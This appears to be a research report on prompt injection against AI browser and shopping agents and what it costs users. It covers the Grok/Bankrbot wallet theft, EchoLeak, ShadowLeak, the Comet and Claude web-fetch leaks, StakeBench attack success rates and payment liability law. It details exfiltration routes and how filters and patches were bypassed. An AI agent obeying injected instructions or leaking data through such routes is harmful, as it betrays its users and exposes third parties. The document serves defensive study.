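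An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored replies from Grok so that one model couldn't pass an injection to another, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the software. CryptoSlate adds that a list of approved recipients, a spending limit or a human confirmation would have changed the outcome. Bankr has since added a stronger block, and account owners can now stop replies on X from triggering transactions.

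Bankr's founder said 80% of the funds had come back. At BeInCrypto's valuation, the remaining 20% was worth about $35,000. CryptoSlate reported that the attacker might keep some of it as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group representing the DRB community called the transfer a theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. Bankr couldn't simply reverse the transfer, so the recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation.

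This case is strong evidence that an injection can move real money when an agent has standing authority to spend it, but much weaker evidence about shopping agents. The attacker could write to Grok directly, Bankrbot acted on public posts, and the attacker did not interrupt a task that a user had given either of them. Most shoppers also pay by card rather than from a cryptocurrency wallet.

### Why so few losses are on record

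These company reports, news stories and incident records don't document any consumer losing money because injected text hijacked a mainstream browser agent such as ChatGPT Atlas, Comet or Claude in Chrome. That is only weak evidence that no such loss has happened. The AI Incident Database's entry on Grok draws on two published articles, and the OECD's monitor collects its cases from news sources, so a theft that nobody wrote about would probably be missing from both.

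A rough formula helps to separate the possible explanations. Let $N$ be the number of pages that agents read, $m$ the share that contain an injected request for payment, and $s$ the chance that an agent tries to obey one. Let $w$ be the chance that such an agent can pay without anyone stopping it, and $r$ the chance that somebody recognises and reports the theft as the work of a hijacked agent. The expected number of recorded thefts is then

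$$R = N \times m \times s \times w \times r.$$

A small value for any one of these factors keeps $R$ low, so a low $R$ can't show by itself which factor is responsible. Suppose that agents read a billion pages with injections as common as in the count of 1.2 billion addresses, and so met about 13,000 injections. If 1% of those asked for money, agents obeyed 15% of the requests, and one in ten of those agents could pay unattended, there would be about two thefts. Each might be for $3, and nobody might report them. Only the frequency of injections in this example comes from a measurement (the 15% is loosely based on Zscaler's result of four out of 26 models), but the example shows that very few thefts might be recorded even if agents were fairly easy to hijack.

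The best-supported explanation is that there have been few serious attacks, meaning that $m$ is small. Google's search and Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 study of closed criminal forums, both suggest this. Proofpoint, which is also a security company, suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch to attacking AI systems because deceiving people still works so well. That may change, as Proofpoint found sellers on the forums offering tools that generate injected emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. The study's examples mostly target files and passwords rather than payments.

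Another plausible explanation is that few agents can pay. It is unclear how many can do so unattended, but the low public trust Wahba reported suggests the number is limited. Google adds that compromised AI systems have often been unable to carry out malicious actions reliably. The one large loss fits this explanation, since Bankrbot could send the money as soon as it read the instruction.

Good defences probably explain part of the record. Most models in Zscaler's test didn't pay, and the attack success rates Anthropic published for its browser agent were already low in late 2025. But the injected text found on live pages has mostly been crude, so resisting it is weak evidence that agents would hold up if skilled attackers took an interest. The bunq demonstration and the Cornell Tech and Yale result suggest that better attacks would get through.

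Some losses may also be counted as ordinary fraud, or as purchases that nobody questioned. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the security company Nametag, said in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat what an authorised agent does as the user's responsibility. If he is right, a bank has little reason to ask whether a web page hijacked the agent. A user may not ask either, especially if the agent finished the task and the charge was $3 for a software licence. Large thefts are harder to overlook, so any hidden losses are more likely to be small. Zscaler found no small payments of this kind in the attackers' wallet, but it checked only that one wallet.

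If strong defences have kept losses down, reported thefts could stay fairly rare as more agents gain the power to pay. But if criminals have stayed away because few agents can pay, giving more agents that power would raise $w$ and give criminals a reason to raise $m$. Doubling both would quadruple the number of thefts, even if the models were no easier to fool.

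## How does private data leave through an agent, and which routes can be closed?

An attacker can steal private data through an agent that can't make payments, because any request the agent sends can carry data out, including a request to load a web page. Developers can close some of these routes and narrow others, but each closure makes the agent less useful.

### Why a theft needs three ingredients

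Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal a user's data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The theft requires all three because the attacker's text has to reach the model, the model has to have access to data worth stealing, and that data has to end up somewhere the attacker can read it.

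An attacker can steal private data through an agent only if the agent reads text the attacker controls, has access to the data, and can send it out. Removing any one of these conditions makes the theft impossible, however persuasive the injected text is, while a better model or detector only makes it less likely. An agent that reads only its user's own notes never receives the attacker's instructions, and an agent with no private data has nothing to leak. If the agent can't send data out, an attacker could fully hijack it while the user's tax return is open and still learn nothing. These restrictions prevent only data theft. A hijacked agent that can't send data out can still delete files or mislead its user, and one without private data can still waste money.

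Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. Blocking that route is often easier than removing the agent's access to private data or outside content, since people use these agents because they can read both. But when users connect tools from several suppliers themselves, no single vendor controls all the routes.

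*The Framing Gap* (2026) tests whether written instructions can protect a secret when an agent keeps all three ingredients. In its tests, a policy against disclosing the secret "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero, while a policy that listed specific forbidden behaviours without that phrase had a leak rate of 48.8%. The ChatGPT product didn't leak the secret in any of 48 valid trials, although the model alone leaked it up to 100% of the time. Something in the product probably helped, but the test couldn't identify what, and 48 trials without a leak are consistent with a true leak rate of about 6%.

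### Why reading the web is a way of sending data

The first part of a web address identifies a server. The rest is text for that server, which usually records it in a log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this by getting the model to request an address on the attacker's server with something private added to the end, such as an email address or a document title, and then reading the log. The server doesn't need to send anything back. An agent that can open any address it writes can therefore send out any data it has access to, even if it can't fill in a form or send an email.

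Attackers can also get data out when the model can't write its own addresses. Suppose the attacker has $K$ web pages and the model chooses which one to open. Each choice tells the attacker something, and $n$ choices can convey up to

$$n \log_2 K \text{ bits.}$$

With ten pages, one for each digit, an agent could reveal a 16-digit card number in 16 requests. With a thousand pages, one for each three-digit combination, it would need only six. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an early attack that sent one character per request. ChatGPT could open ten addresses per prompt at the time, so the attack could extract ten characters per prompt, which is enough for many passwords.

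### The other exits

Images are a common way for data to leak because browsers load them automatically. If a hijacked model puts private data in an image's address and includes the image in its answer, the browser sends the data as soon as it displays the answer.

An ordinary link usually sends data out only if the user clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a phishing email trigger a search of the user's inbox. Copilot then displayed a link containing the results in characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a leak in its Amazon Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

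Some chat apps can leak data through a link even if nobody clicks it. Slack and Discord fetch links posted in a conversation to show a preview, and Willison (2024) points out that this can send data to an attacker's server. PromptArmor, a security company, found the same problem when people use the agent OpenClaw through Telegram. Developers can turn off previews for messages their software posts to Slack.

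A web form sends whatever the agent enters to whoever runs it, and some forms accept data through a web address alone. Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes an attack that used this method on the email product Superhuman. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, an email containing injected instructions caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

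Search queries can also leak data. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes a test agent with access to company records and a web search tool. A manipulated blog post led the agent to look up confidential project information and send it to the attacker's server through the search tool. An attacker can also use an ordinary search engine. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes an attack that combines stolen data with rare search terms in queries, which the attacker then reads in Google's reporting tool for website owners.

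An agent can leak private data by email even if it can send messages only to its own user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send its user messages without approval. Willison reports that an injection could place external images in such a message, so that data leaked when the user opened it. The agent could also create OneDrive download links that worked without a further login, and an attacker who obtained one could download the whole document.

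### Trail of Bits' audit of browsers

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published an audit of several browsers with built-in agents. It divides the system into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each of which should be separate from the others), and the wider internet. It then sorts unwanted movements of data between these zones into four classes:

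- **INJECTION:** untrusted text enters the agent's conversation.
- **CTX_IN ("context in"):** private data from websites or browsing history enters the conversation.
- **REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in"):** the agent uses the conversation to change something on the user's side, such as which account is logged in.
- **CTX_OUT ("context out"):** data from the conversation leaves in an outside request.

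An attacker who has both INJECTION and CTX_OUT can steal what the user has told the agent. Adding CTX_IN exposes the user's accounts too, because the browsers reused the user's cookies when the agent opened a page. In one demonstration, Trail of Bits sent a malicious message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages and sent them out. If the agent could type on the page, it could send the data through Instagram's own chat.

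Three of the classes correspond closely to Willison's trifecta, while REV_CTX_IN covers a less obvious route. Trail of Bits built a page that got an agent to silently log the user into an account the attacker controlled. The user might then enter private information there, thinking it was her own account. A filter that searched the agent's requests for private data would find none, because the user would send it herself.

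Trail of Bits didn't name the browsers, because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, and it gave no success rates. The audit is good evidence that these routes existed in real products, but it can't show how often attacks would succeed against the best models now.

### EchoLeak: four defences and an approved website

In January 2025, Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot could retrieve an employee's emails, files and Teams chats, so an attacker could potentially steal any of these. The attacker could start the attack by emailing the employee, who didn't need to click on anything.

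*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs got past each defence. Microsoft's detector missed the injection because the email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Aim Labs also made the email long and split it into sections on different workplace topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many questions.

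When the employee later asked such a question, the model put sensitive data from its context into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser could load images only from a list of approved sites, so Aim Labs used an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data to the attacker's server.

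Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These options restore a boundary between Copilot and outside content, but Copilot may then miss a customer's email it needs to answer a question.

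Microsoft rated EchoLeak, a flaw in a widely used product, 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

The same work describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. The request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in any log on the user's computer or company network. A company therefore can't rely on monitoring its own network to catch leaks from an agent that runs elsewhere.

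### Comet: files on the user's computer

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that put local files at risk, including saved passwords and access keys. The attack targeted Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Zenity Labs sent a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and an injection far below them. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the injection sent the agent to another site, which presented searching local folders as a step in accepting the meeting.

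Comet found a file of dummy credentials, read it, and opened a web address that included the file's contents. In one version, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data, when the leak could no longer be undone. In a version that ran entirely in the background, no warning appeared.

Zenity Labs reported the problem in October 2025. Perplexity then changed Comet's code to block the agent from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. In January 2026, Zenity Labs bypassed this first patch by writing the file's address slightly differently. It confirmed on 13 February that a second patch worked.

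This repair blocked the agent's access to local files. The agent can still send data out by opening outside pages, since a browser agent that can't open them is of little use. Users can still open local files themselves, so they lose only the agent's help with them. But the block doesn't protect data in online accounts. Zenity (2026) also disclosed attacks on agentic browsers that stole credentials from logged-in sessions, including from the password manager 1Password.

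### Claude's web-fetch tool: spelling with links

Anthropic designed Claude's web-page tool to prevent the usual kind of leak, in which a hijacked model adds a secret to an attacker's address and visits it. The software was meant to open only exact addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned (Willison, 2026), so Claude couldn't visit an address it had written itself, however well the injection worked.

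But the tool also allowed Claude to follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul, who reported the vulnerability, built a site with a link for each letter and an injection that led Claude to spell out information about its user by following the links. This worked without Claude writing an address. Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memories of past conversations. The site showed the injection only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for others to discover.

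In September 2025, Anthropic's developer documentation had already listed links from previously fetched pages among the permitted addresses and warned that some risk remained. Willison examined the consumer version at the time and concluded that attackers couldn't use it to steal data. The designers had blocked addresses that the model composed itself, but they hadn't accounted for the information it could send by choosing among existing ones.

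Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. It did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. The fix makes research less convenient, because Claude can no longer go from a contents page to a chapter unless the user or a search supplies the chapter's address.

### What each closure costs

Logged-out browsing protects data that is available only through the user's accounts. The agent shopping for printer ink couldn't order from the buyer's account, but a malicious listing couldn't use it to read her past orders either. The conversation and any stored memories would still be at risk, and Paul's attack needed only those. A user can turn memory off, but she would then have to repeat her preferences.

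As a compromise, the buyer could log in to the marketplace in one browser profile and keep her email and bank in another. An agent hijacked in the first profile could then reach her marketplace account but not her inbox. Trail of Bits recommends the stricter step of running the agent's tools in an isolated browser without the user's cookies, history or stored data. This is safer but much less convenient, because the user has to log in again whenever a task needs an account. An ordinary second profile may leave local files exposed, since Comet reached them through the browser's normal ability to open files.

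Lists of allowed sites work well only if none of the listed sites can pass data to a stranger, which is hard to ensure. Superhuman's list included the domain that hosts Google Forms, and Salesforce's included an expired domain that security researchers were able to register. Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a site whose purpose is to record incoming requests. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, and PromptArmor showed that an injection could use this access to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a similar route out of Claude's code-running environment.

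OpenAI points out that even a carefully chosen site may redirect the agent elsewhere. Data can also leave without a redirect, for example through a marketplace that lets buyers message sellers. A short list of approved sites leaves an attacker fewer routes but makes most of the web unavailable, while a long one is harder to check. OpenAI also warns that strict lists can trigger so many alerts that users learn to click through them.

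Blocking addresses that the model composed is more flexible. OpenAI's version, Safe Url, uses an index of public web addresses collected by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can automatically open an address in this index, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, the agent looks for another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI also uses Safe Url for page visits in Atlas and for searches and page visits in Deep Research. The index misses pages that are new or that a site generates for one person, such as a filtered list of cartridges, so ChatGPT can't open them automatically.

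Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls this a significant improvement, but notes that an attacker can still assign a letter or digit to each of 36 pages already in the index. It suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. An attacker would then need a different set of pages for each position in the secret, or 160 pages instead of ten for a 16-digit card number, though a large website could have that many. OpenAI also has to apply the check in every product, and its earlier protections were missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS.

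Trail of Bits proposes limiting an agent's requests according to where the content in the conversation came from. An agent that has read nothing from outside could send requests freely. After reading one site, it could contact only that site, and after reading two, it could send no requests at all. This would stop a malicious page from using the agent to send data from the user's mailbox to another server, but it would also stop the agent from comparing two shops and then ordering from the cheaper one. Data could still leak within a single site, for example through Instagram's chat.

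Withholding private data from the agent is the most dependable protection, because it works even when an attacker controls the agent and every route out is open. Willison wrote in August 2026 that he wanted to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For coding agents, he recommends access keys that work only on test accounts with strict spending limits. The ink buyer could give her agent the cartridge number and withhold her order history, but the shop would still need her delivery address. Letting the agent use that address only for the order requires software that tracks data inside the system.

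Some tasks leave even less data to withhold. An agent that summarises a mailbox has to read the messages, many of which strangers wrote. To make this kind of theft impossible, the developer would have to close every route by which data could leave. The agent could then show its user a plain-text summary without images or links, but it couldn't look anything up on the web or send a reply.

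## How large can the loss from a hijacked agent be?

The worst-case loss is the most a user could lose before anyone stops a hijacked agent, given the agent's permissions. For money, a user can usually calculate it from her balances, her spending limits and how long she would take to notice a theft. No similar calculation works for private data, because the harm depends on what strangers later do with it. The worst-case loss also doesn't measure how likely the loss is, which matters when deciding whether to accept the risk.

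### Start from what the agent can do

A hijacked agent no longer follows its user's instructions, so an instruction such as "spend no more than $50" can't limit the loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term blast radius for everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before somebody has to give a new authorisation. An agent's blast radius depends on its login credentials, file permissions, network connections and tools, and on any services that will act for it.

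The first step is to list the accounts the agent can use, the payment methods it can charge, the data it can read and the routes by which it can send data out. The request for printer ink involved one marketplace and one card. But if the user is also logged in to her email in the same browser, her mailbox belongs on the list, even though buying ink doesn't require it.

The second step is to add whatever those items unlock, then whatever the new items unlock, until the list stops growing. If $R_0$ is the first list, each round gives

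$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{x : R_k \text{ contains everything needed to open } x\}.$$

A hijacked agent could go to a second shop where the user has an account, request a new password, and read the reset link in her mailbox. If that shop has stored a card, that card is at risk too, even though the user never gave it to the agent. Even an agent that can only read email and open web pages is dangerous, because an attacker can request the reset himself and have the agent send him the link. *User Account Access Graphs* warns that nobody can detect such problems by examining each account separately.

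### What a mailbox unlocks

*The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter) tested logins and password resets at 50 major websites in late 2024. At 49 of them, a user could log in with a single factor, such as a password. Only eight of these accepted an emailed code or link on its own, but counting password resets, access to the user's email was enough to get into an account at 44.

Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone, helped a lot. Of the 33 sites that offered it, only six still let someone into an account with access to the user's email alone after the researchers turned it on. But only one of the 33 required new users to use it.

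This protection is weaker if the agent can also read the user's text messages, for example because they are open in another browser tab. Some sites ask for a password and a texted code but also let a texted code reset the password, so access to the text messages alone is enough. According to the access rules that Wang, Arora and Reiter list, email and text messages together would open 25 of the 33 sites. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) scores an account with several alternative ways in by the weakest one, because that one determines the account's security.

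The number of accounts actually at risk is probably somewhat lower, because these counts don't account for checks that block unusual logins. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, examined 239 websites some years earlier. Email could reset the password at 92.5% of them but was enough to take over an account at only 81.1%, partly because some sites blocked abnormal logins. Such checks may do less against a hijacked agent, since it logs in from the user's own computer.

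Personal details can unlock accounts too. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) maps chains of accounts in which information from one helps an attacker get past the checks on the next. A complete list therefore has to include the information the agent can obtain as well as the actions it can take.

Users shouldn't rely on memory to make this list. For *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people and mapped which of their accounts, devices and passwords gave access to others. Participants underestimated the importance of their most critical accounts and devices. The sample was small, but 16 of the 20 either studied computer science or were interested in information security, so a less technical group would probably do no better.

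An agent used at work may have access to far more. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance specialist in healthcare explains that if someone with access to patient records creates an agent, the agent can expose those records to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. An attacker who hijacks the agent gains access to everything its creator was entitled to see.

### An upper limit for money

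Once the list is complete, the money part is simple arithmetic. Let $B$ be the balance available to the agent, $L$ the most it can spend in a day, and $D$ the number of days until someone discovers the theft and stops it. The agent can't spend more than the balance, and it can't spend more than the daily limit on any day, so the worst-case loss is

$$W = \min(B,\ L \times D).$$

A prepaid card holding $100 can lose $100, however long the theft goes unnoticed. An account holding $8,000 with a daily limit of $2,000 can lose $6,000 if the user discovers the theft after three days. If she takes four days or longer, she can lose all $8,000.

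The formula's accuracy depends on choosing $B$ and $D$ correctly. If the prepaid card tops up automatically from a bank account, $B$ has to include the money in that account. For a credit card, $B$ is the unused credit. If the daily limit resets at midnight, $D$ should count calendar days, because a theft that starts at 11:55 p.m. can use two days' limits in ten minutes. A user whose agent has several payment methods should add up their limits, counting any shared balance only once. The result still leaves out indirect costs, such as a late fee on rent the user can no longer pay.

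A limit on each payment doesn't cap the total loss. Suppose an agent may spend up to $5 at a time without asking, with no cumulative limit. If hijacked, it could make ten $4 payments a day without breaking the rule, taking $40 a day, or $1,200 in 30 days. With a hundred such payments a day, it could take $12,000 over the same period if the balance allowed it. A cumulative limit of $5 a day would cap the 30-day loss at $150.

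*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the general problem as actions that are safe individually but dangerous together, and includes budget caps among its remedies. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which the software deducts each action from a cumulative budget before carrying it out. If the software updated the total only afterwards, several payments sent at the same moment could all pass the check.

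Small payments may also take longer to notice, which increases $D$. The fake documentation site that Zscaler found asked for $3, an amount many people would overlook on a card statement.

### What makes the same theft worse

How soon a theft is discovered depends partly on the agent's permissions. Many websites send an email when someone logs in or resets a password, and Wang, Arora and Reiter point out that an intruder who controls the mailbox can delete these alerts or turn them off. An intruder could do the same to a bank's emailed payment alerts. If the user with $8,000 relied on those, a hijacked agent that could manage her mailbox might hide the theft until she next checked her balance. Her estimate of three days would then be too low, and the loss could rise from $6,000 to the full $8,000.

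An injection can also outlast the page it came from. McKerchar warns in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that an instruction saved in an agent's memory survives the end of a session and takes effect every time the memory loads. If a user blocks one card, closes the browser, and gives the same agent a new card a week later, $D$ runs until somebody removes the instruction.

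How much of the loss is permanent depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. A bank may refund a card payment, depending on who is liable, but the Grok wallet's money came back only because the attacker cooperated. A hijacked agent can also do permanent damage without spending anything. *Owner-Harm* (2026) lists irreversible deletion of an owner's data as one harm, and lost files can be worth more than the owner has in the bank. The safest assumption for a worst-case estimate is that nothing can be recovered.

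So far, these limits apply to one user. A developer or a bank has to consider everyone whose agents run on the same model, because one malicious page can hijack many of them. If $N$ agents read the page, a share $h$ of them obey it, and each can lose at most $W$, the total loss is at most

$$N \times h \times W.$$

In the earlier example, 100,000 agents read a malicious listing. If 1% of them obeyed it and each could lose $6,000, the total loss could reach $6 million. If the attack worked on nearly every agent, even users with $100 prepaid cards could lose almost $10 million in total. A low limit protects each user well, but it may still leave an attacker with a large reward.

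### Why data has no such limit

A developer can limit how much data an agent sends, but the harm depends little on the amount. A nine-digit US social security number contains about 30 bits of information, slightly less than a four-letter word takes up in ordinary computer text. A limit low enough to block the number would also block almost every useful message.

A user who discovers a theft of money can stop it by blocking the card, but discovering a data leak doesn't end the harm, because nobody can recall the copies or check that a stranger has deleted them. Quickly replacing a leaked password or card number may prevent most of the damage, but the user can't replace her medical history or take back what she wrote in old emails. Wang, Arora and Reiter also list names, dates of birth and social security numbers as details that are hard to change but that some websites may require for account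 access.

The harm also depends on who gets the data and how they use it. Many shops have a customer's home address, usually without any harm to her. If she is hiding from a violent former partner, the same address could put her life in danger if he got it. The agent's permissions are identical in both cases, so she can't judge from them how bad a leak would be. The harm may also come years later, after someone has combined the address with information from another source.

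Some leaks do little harm. A stranger who learns which printer someone owns can't do much with it. Insurers can estimate the average cost of a data breach, but there is no equivalent of $\min(B,\ L \times D)$ for calculating the most harm a leak could cause, given an agent's permissions. The user can limit which data is at risk by keeping the rest out of the agent's reach. She still has to judge how bad disclosure of the remaining data would be, and she may judge wrongly.

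### People who never used the agent

A user can accept a risk to her own data, but her mailbox also contains other people's. A friend may have written to her about an illness, or a colleague about his salary. They didn't choose the agent and probably don't know that it reads their messages. If the agent leaks a message, its sender may never find out.

A hijacked agent can also harm people by contacting them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that an agent with permission to send emails or post on social media can spread malware and phishing links widely. A message from a friend's real account is more convincing than one from a stranger. If the recipients' own agents read the message, the attack could spread further without anyone clicking anything.

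Hijacked shopping agents can also harm sellers and the platform that runs the shop. Wang and colleagues ran their shopping tests as part of StakeBench, a benchmark published in June 2026 that groups attacks by whether they harm users, sellers or the platform. The tests use OneStopMarket, a simulated store from WebArena, a public test environment for web agents. Harm to users includes leaked data, unwanted purchases and altered orders. An agent can harm sellers when it cancels an order because of a false safety warning or posts a bad review that repeats an attacker's claims. It can harm the platform when it obeys fake notices in the platform's name or gets stuck moving between product pages.

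StakeBench has 22 attack templates, each adapted to 12 product categories, which gives 264 cases. Thirteen templates are indirect, with the attacker's text in the shop's reviews. The other nine are direct and serve only for comparison, because they put the attacker in a much stronger position. Wang and colleagues tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran every case three times on each of the four combinations, for a total of 3,168 runs. GPT-5 also judged each run by the agent's actions and the final state of the shop. In the runs that human reviewers checked, it agreed with them 91% of the time about whether the attack had succeeded.

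Indirect attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination, and direct attacks in 77% to 92%. Indirect attacks on sellers succeeded 57% to 60% of the time, and those on users about 50%. The rates for the platform, 46% to 48%, are harder to interpret because every indirect attack on a user or seller also counts as at least one kind of harm to the platform, so most of them come from the same runs.

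Success rates differ very widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The table lists the rates for five kinds of indirect attack, with a range where the templates for one kind had different rates.

| What the hijacked agent does | NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | BrowserUse, GPT-5 | NanoBrowser, Gemini | BrowserUse, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts order details or personal data in a public review | 0–3% | 0% | 44–53% | 11–28% |
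| Buys the product the attacker prefers | 83–89% | 89–100% | 64–75% | 53–64% |
| Changes the delivery address or another order detail | 0–17% | 3–89% | 83% | 83–86% |
| Places several orders instead of one | 0% | 0–67% | 36–75% | 14–42% |
| Cancels a purchase because of a false warning | 56–97% | 86–92% | 75–86% | 64–78% |

NanoBrowser with GPT-5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, 42%. That figure overstates the risk to private data, which this agent almost never leaked, and greatly understates the risk of unwanted purchases. The results also depend on the software that runs the model. One of the attacks on order details succeeded 17% of the time when GPT-5 ran in NanoBrowser and 89% when it ran in BrowserUse.

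A success rate also counts every successful attack equally, however much the user loses. Buying the attacker's preferred product may cost the user only the difference between two similar items, while a changed delivery address can cost her the whole order. In a separate test of induced purchases, Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 71% to 79% of the time when the attacker's product was in the category the user wanted, but only 28% to 31% when it wasn't. In at least some of these tests, the user's request also allowed the agent to buy an alternative that reviews recommended. The high rates therefore partly reflect how much the user left to the agent's judgement, and many of the successful attacks might have cost her little.

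It can be hard to assign a loss to one party. StakeBench counts the repeated orders as harm to the seller, although the user pays for the extra items. In one template, the agent reads in a review that the shop is losing single orders and that agents must place three separate ones. Each order looks normal and could fall below a limit on individual payments, so only a cumulative limit would catch the pattern.

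Users may also get the least warning when they are the victims. Attacks on sellers disrupted the user's task in 35% to 39% of runs, while attacks on users did so in about 19%. Attacks that disrupt the task less can go unnoticed for longer, which makes $D$ larger for the attacks that cost the user money.

The rates are dated and come from only one simulated shop and two agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rates may understate the danger to more capable agents. BrowserUse followed an injected purchase instruction 97% of the time when it started at the malicious text, but 71% when it had to complete the whole task, apparently because it sometimes failed before reaching the text. A more capable agent would reach the text more often, but it might also be better at ignoring it, as Anthropic's results for its newer models suggest, so it could be hijacked either more or less often overall.

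## Who pays when an agent is tricked into a payment?

Whether the user gets her money back depends mostly on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. Banks in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom generally have to refund unauthorised payments, apart from a limited amount, while the user usually bears the loss on a payment she authorised. A payment by a hijacked agent fits neither category well, because the user authorised the agent but an attacker chose the payment. State of AI, a website that follows the industry, reports that no court has decided how the US rules apply to agents and no regulator has specified when an agent's payment counts as authorised.

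Suppose the ink buyer's hijacked agent pays $400 to a stranger on a page outside the marketplace. No goods arrive, and she reports the payment to her bank the next morning.

### The United States

Regulation E governs debit cards and electronic bank transfers in the US. Under its definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account.

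The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, covers people who exceed the authority they were given. If a consumer lends her card to a relative or co-worker who spends more than she agreed to, she is fully liable until she notifies the bank. But a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or code from her through fraud or robbery.

Who bears the loss depends on who made the $400 payment. If the agent is like the relative, the user gave it access to her account and bears the whole loss. If the attacker made the payment through the agent, the bank owes her a refund, because he had no authority and she got no benefit. If the agent is software like the browser and doesn't count as a person, the user initiated the payment herself and the definition wouldn't cover it. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, notes that Regulation E doesn't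 settle whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds. As of November 2026, it had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents.

Lawyers disagree about who pays. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers disputes between users and banks largely settled. In the firm's view, a user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless she has told the bank that she withdrew permission or the bank breached its own security procedures. Painter told Kiplinger that banks see it in much the same way. But Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that AI tools could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents banks, finds that existing consumer protection rules have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents.

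So "largely settled" looks too confident. Goodwin's reading fits an agent that orders the wrong cartridge, because the agent has exceeded its authority much as a careless relative might. It fits a hijack less well, because the commentary makes the consumer responsible for someone she chose to trust, and she never chose the attacker. The consumer's claim is probably strongest if the agent typed her card number into the attacker's page and he charged the card himself later, since he then obtained the number by fraud. But a bank could still reply that he got it from the agent, not from her.

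The benefit condition could defeat some claims no matter who made the payment. In Wang and colleagues' simulated shop, attacks often got agents to buy the attacker's preferred product. If that product arrives and works, the user has received something for her money, even though an attacker chose it.

Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a Goodwin article reprinted by Mondaq, explains that a credit card payment is authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority is what others can reasonably infer from the user's conduct, and it arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. But the Act also lets a consumer dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the $400 was supposedly for ink, she can use that right without proving that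 the payment was unauthorised. This makes a credit card safer than a debit card for an agent's purchases, although the right may not help if the attacker presented the payment as a donation or a transfer.

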